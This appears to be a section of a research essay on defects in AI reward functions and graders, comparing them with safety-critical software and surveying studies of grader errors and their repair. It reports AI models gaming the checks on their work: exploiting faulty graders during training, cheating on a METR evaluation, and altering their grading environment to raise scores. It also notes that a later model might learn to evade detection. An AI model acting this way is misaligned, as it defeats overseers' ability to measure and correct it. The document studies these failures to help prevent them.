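The 0.8% mostly reflects conformance errors. A reward function is itself a specification, so it can also contain specification errors, like the one in the cleaning robot's reward, which this figure leaves out. The SHOLIS project gives a rough idea of how common such errors might be. After two formal reviews of its specification, proof still revealed about one fault for every six pages. If 200 lines fill four pages, that rate implies a 49% chance of at least one fault, and the rate counts only the faults that the proofs exposed.

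Such errors easily survive proof. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool for comparing formal specifications with requirements in English. In its sample of specifications in the programming language Dafny, all those that the researchers had labelled defective passed verification. Mathematical statements have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, including an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs. The audit reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

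Defenders of high-assurance methods can reply that designers can also check a specification by running it on examples whose correct result they already know. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a system that turns formal specifications into executable code for this purpose, and *AfterVibe* (2026) notes that the system catches errors that a language model misses when it only reads the specification. For a reward function, the examples can be short episodes that people rank in advance. Knox and colleagues needed only three such episodes (parking, crashing and arriving) to expose the error in CARLA's reward.

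Designers can also state general properties that any good objective should have. One for the cleaning robot is that it should earn nothing by returning the room to its original state. Its current reward fails this test. Suppose the designers instead reward the fall in the amount of dirt on the floor, where D₀ is the amount at the start and D_T the amount at the end:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

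All the intermediate amounts cancel, so the robot loses as much by emptying its bin as it gains by sweeping. The designers could have found the original error by checking this property, even if nobody had thought of the bin. They can check such properties without a complete specification, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends partial specifications at points of likely ambiguity as a low-effort safeguard.

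Independent authors can catch some of what the designers overlook. *claimcheck* has one language model restate a formal specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, so that the restatement cannot just repeat it. In a similar check by Dan and colleagues, one engineer repaired a task description, and a second engineer who had seen neither the original description nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

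This method shows that the tests accept one independent correct solution, but not that they reject wrong ones. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used an AI model to attack 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks and found that 23 accepted a wrong solution. AI models also judged which solutions were wrong, so the count is uncertain. Still, anyone reviewing an objective should have a second person or program try to score well without doing the task.

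### Training can find rare defects

Ed Adams's failure rates describe ordinary customer use, while training tries a very large number of outputs. If an output triggers a defect with probability *p*, the chance of at least one trigger in N outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A small experimental run with 500 steps of 256 outputs produces 128,000 outputs. A defect with *p* of one in 10,000 would be triggered about 13 times, and one with *p* of one in a million would have a 12% chance of being triggered at least once.

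A single appearance can have a large effect. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and give each one a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, that answer's advantage is about 2.6. If four receive 1, each of those four has an advantage of 1. A lone success on a hard task therefore gets the strongest reinforcement, even if the grader accepted it by mistake.

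In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using graders with different kinds of errors. Because they knew the right answers, they could plant errors in the grader and still measure true accuracy. Random errors and rejections of correct answers written in a common format slowed training but hardly changed the final result. The harm was much greater when the grader accepted wrong answers in a way the model could learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy of one of the models as 85.6% with a correct grader. When the grader also accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword, accuracy reached 64.3% with one keyword and fell to 0.6% with another.

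The difference depended on what else the model did when it used the keyword. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the true advantage over all the outputs S_t that contained a trigger *t*:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(y), for y in S_t

Here A* is the advantage a correct grader would give. The harmless-looking keyword with the worst result belonged to a style of answer that was usually wrong, and training reinforced the whole style. Triggers that were uncommon at first and had a negative C(t) usually became rarer, so training does not exploit every defect.

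The number of grader errors poorly predicted how much they harmed the trained model. In one version, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When it accepted only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial error rate was lower but the final model was worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) similarly reports that repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

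AI systems also exploit flaws that nobody planted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

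| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. These figures come from an evaluation, so they do not directly show what happened during training.

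Rates of exploitation vary a lot between models and graders. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% on tasks that required tools. Rajan found that 22.4% of 49 coding tasks accepted a wrong solution from an older AI model and 57.8% accepted one from a newer model. Both models could see part of the reference solution, which a system in training normally could not. Without that access, the newer model's rate fell to 32%.

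Weak graders don't always harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on the natural flaws in a set of programming tests. It reports that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. The flaws did not become more common over 800 training steps. This is good evidence that some defects remain harmless, but it covers only one set of simple programming tasks.

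Later deliberate searches for defects in Tokeneer also weaken the estimate of 0.8%. After those searches, its density was 0.50 defects per KLOC. A 200-line objective with that density would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one defect.

The usual reply is that developers can monitor training and repair the grader when a model begins to exploit it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models were copying existing solutions left in their training environments, and that the copies were then removed and the test files protected. Gupta and Joshi mention a project in which stronger graders reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success. People who build or use training tasks told Epoch AI that exploitation was a major concern and that preventing it took many rounds of revision.

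Some of this work can happen before training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted common mistakes in small graders and tested them with automatically generated wrong answers, using tests that can run on an ordinary computer. An automated search found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials for both the mathematics grader and the grader for tool commands. In the same trials, it found none in stricter versions of the graders. The search used a fixed pool of answers, so the stricter versions could still have defects.

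Occasional use of a trusted grader can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step let a model recover from errors that would otherwise have stopped its progress. Errors that made performance collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the model kept triggering the faulty grader but also learned to give correct answers.

Repairs need careful checking. In Rajan's experiment, an AI model wrote new tests to block known exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the correct solution. A second AI model rated seven of eight tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Monitoring also has limits. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but warned that a later model with fewer visible problems might have learned to avoid detection.

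### Changing objectives and models

The Shuttle team kept error records for decades and tightly controlled changes to a single program. AI developers often write new objectives for each model, so they have less time to find errors and fewer past errors to learn from.

Even an objective that nobody edits can become less reliable. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer's command line. People and AI models had reviewed the tasks and looked for exploits before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found that 28 of them (31%) needed repair:

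| Problem | Share of the 28 tasks |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 57% |
| Outside software, websites or services have changed | 43% |
| Computing environment or resource limits are inadequate | 29% |

Some tasks had more than one problem. The changes in outside software and services alone affected about 12 tasks, and no review before release could have detected them. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 percentage points, though the overall ranking stayed similar. Improved models can also reach parts of a task that earlier models never reached, and the grader then has to score solutions its designers had not considered.

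Reusing checked components would reduce the new code in each objective. Graders for different tasks can share the program that runs the tests, reads their results and compares answers. Dan and colleagues corrected one such program that had misread test results in 47 tasks. If a shared component of 200 lines cost $80,000 to $200,000 to check, it would add $125 to $312 per task in their final set of 642, which is less than Mechanize's $500 for a whole task.

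About half of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed had their main defect in the grading setup or computing environment, where reuse would help most. Most of the rest had instructions or tests that were wrong for the particular task. Reuse would not prevent those errors, so people would have to check each new task separately.

A checked component can also fail in a new setting, as the guidance software from the Ariane 4 did on the Ariane 5. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different forms. Developers therefore need to record a component's settings and assumptions along with its code, and check them again for each use.

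A record of past errors can be built without the decades the Shuttle programme took. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents combine public error reports with logs of earlier attempts and suggest repairs for people to review. The system's reported accuracy implies that it flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 on the final list of repaired tasks. It missed the other eight, even though the comparison favours the system because it had helped to create the list. The system can help people decide where to look, but it can't replace their review.

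### Short formulas with learned parts

A five-line reward function may depend on a program with billions of learned values. The cleaning robot's reward depends on how much dirt the robot has picked up. If a neural network estimates that amount from camera images, a reviewer who checks only the five lines learns little about whether the robot will clean the floor. A simulator can also have errors that don't show in the reward function.

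Graders that use language models can accept wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based mathematics grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's errors were worse for training, because a model trained with it may learn to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

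A grader that is accurate before training can also fail during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several mathematics graders during training and used GPT-4o as an independent judge. One grader, a small language model trained for grading, had performed well on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, its scores rose far above GPT-4o's, and the true performance of the model being trained later collapsed. Neither problem occurred with the rule-based grader.

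Engineers can respond by verifying the connection between the exact and learned parts and limiting how much the learned part can affect the result. The connection matters because most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were at such boundaries. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grader ran in the same environment the AI agent had just used, so the agent could influence its score by changing something outside the submitted code. Dan and colleagues' version copies only the submitted changes into a clean environment and grades them there.

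Designers can limit the learned part with a cap. Let V be the score from a verified part, such as the weight of dirt removed, and L the score from a learned part, such as a camera's rating of tidiness. L is always between 0 and *b*. If a system finds the behaviour with the highest total score, then

V(chosen) + L(chosen) ≥ V(best) + L(best)

where "best" means the behaviour with the highest V. Since L(chosen) is at most *b* and L(best) is at least 0,

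V(chosen) ≥ V(best) − b

If the robot can earn 100 points for removing dirt and at most 5 for tidiness, it will lose at most 5 points of cleaning by fooling the camera. This limit holds only if the robot finds the highest possible total, and it doesn't protect the tidiness score. If tidiness matters most, the designers must give it a larger share of the points, which weakens the guarantee.

Testing can also put a statistical limit on the learned part's errors. If a grader rejects 3,000 wrong answers in a row, it probably accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong answers, by the 3/n rule. But that holds only for answers like those in the test. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring the grader's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

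### Which objectives could reach low defect rates

Low defect rates seem most achievable for narrow control tasks and exact graders. A narrow control task has a few measured quantities and clear limits, like the wind limits in SHOLIS. In a small enough task, such as Booth and colleagues' grid with food and water, a program can calculate the behaviour that earns the most reward and compare it with what the designer wanted. This comparison would have exposed the errors that more than half of their experts made. For larger control tasks, the argument for low defect rates relies mainly on their similarity to safety-critical software, since the Praxis projects did not involve reward functions.

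There is more direct evidence for graders. Rajan used the same AI model to attack tasks from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks that accepted a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

The first two benchmarks grade changes to software, and a few tests can cover only a small part of the software's possible behaviour. The last one grades scientific results such as fitted values and reconstructed maps, which a program can often compare directly with a reference. A longer attack on 61 of the scientific tasks also found no exploits, though by the 3/n rule up to about 5% of such tasks could still be vulnerable to it.

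Exact comparison does not remove the need for careful checks. Rajan also took correct scientific results, corrupted them in known ways and gave them to 40 of the graders. Five graders accepted a clearly wrong result, and the attacks had found none of these weaknesses. Four were easy to fix, but the fifth required an expert to decide how large an error was acceptable.

Broad human goals, such as giving good medical advice, are much harder. Developers often express them as rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak grader increasingly marked criteria as met when they were not. A stronger grader avoided this, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to 78.4% of the questions. Even when applied more accurately, the criteria did not capture what made an answer good.

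Designers of hand-written AI objectives can still remove contradictions, test examples and ask independent people to look for loopholes. However, they have no complete reference against which to count the remaining errors, so they can't calculate a figure like the 0.8% for a 200-line program. Spending $1,000 per line would make the text more consistent, but it would not settle disagreements about what the objectives should be.
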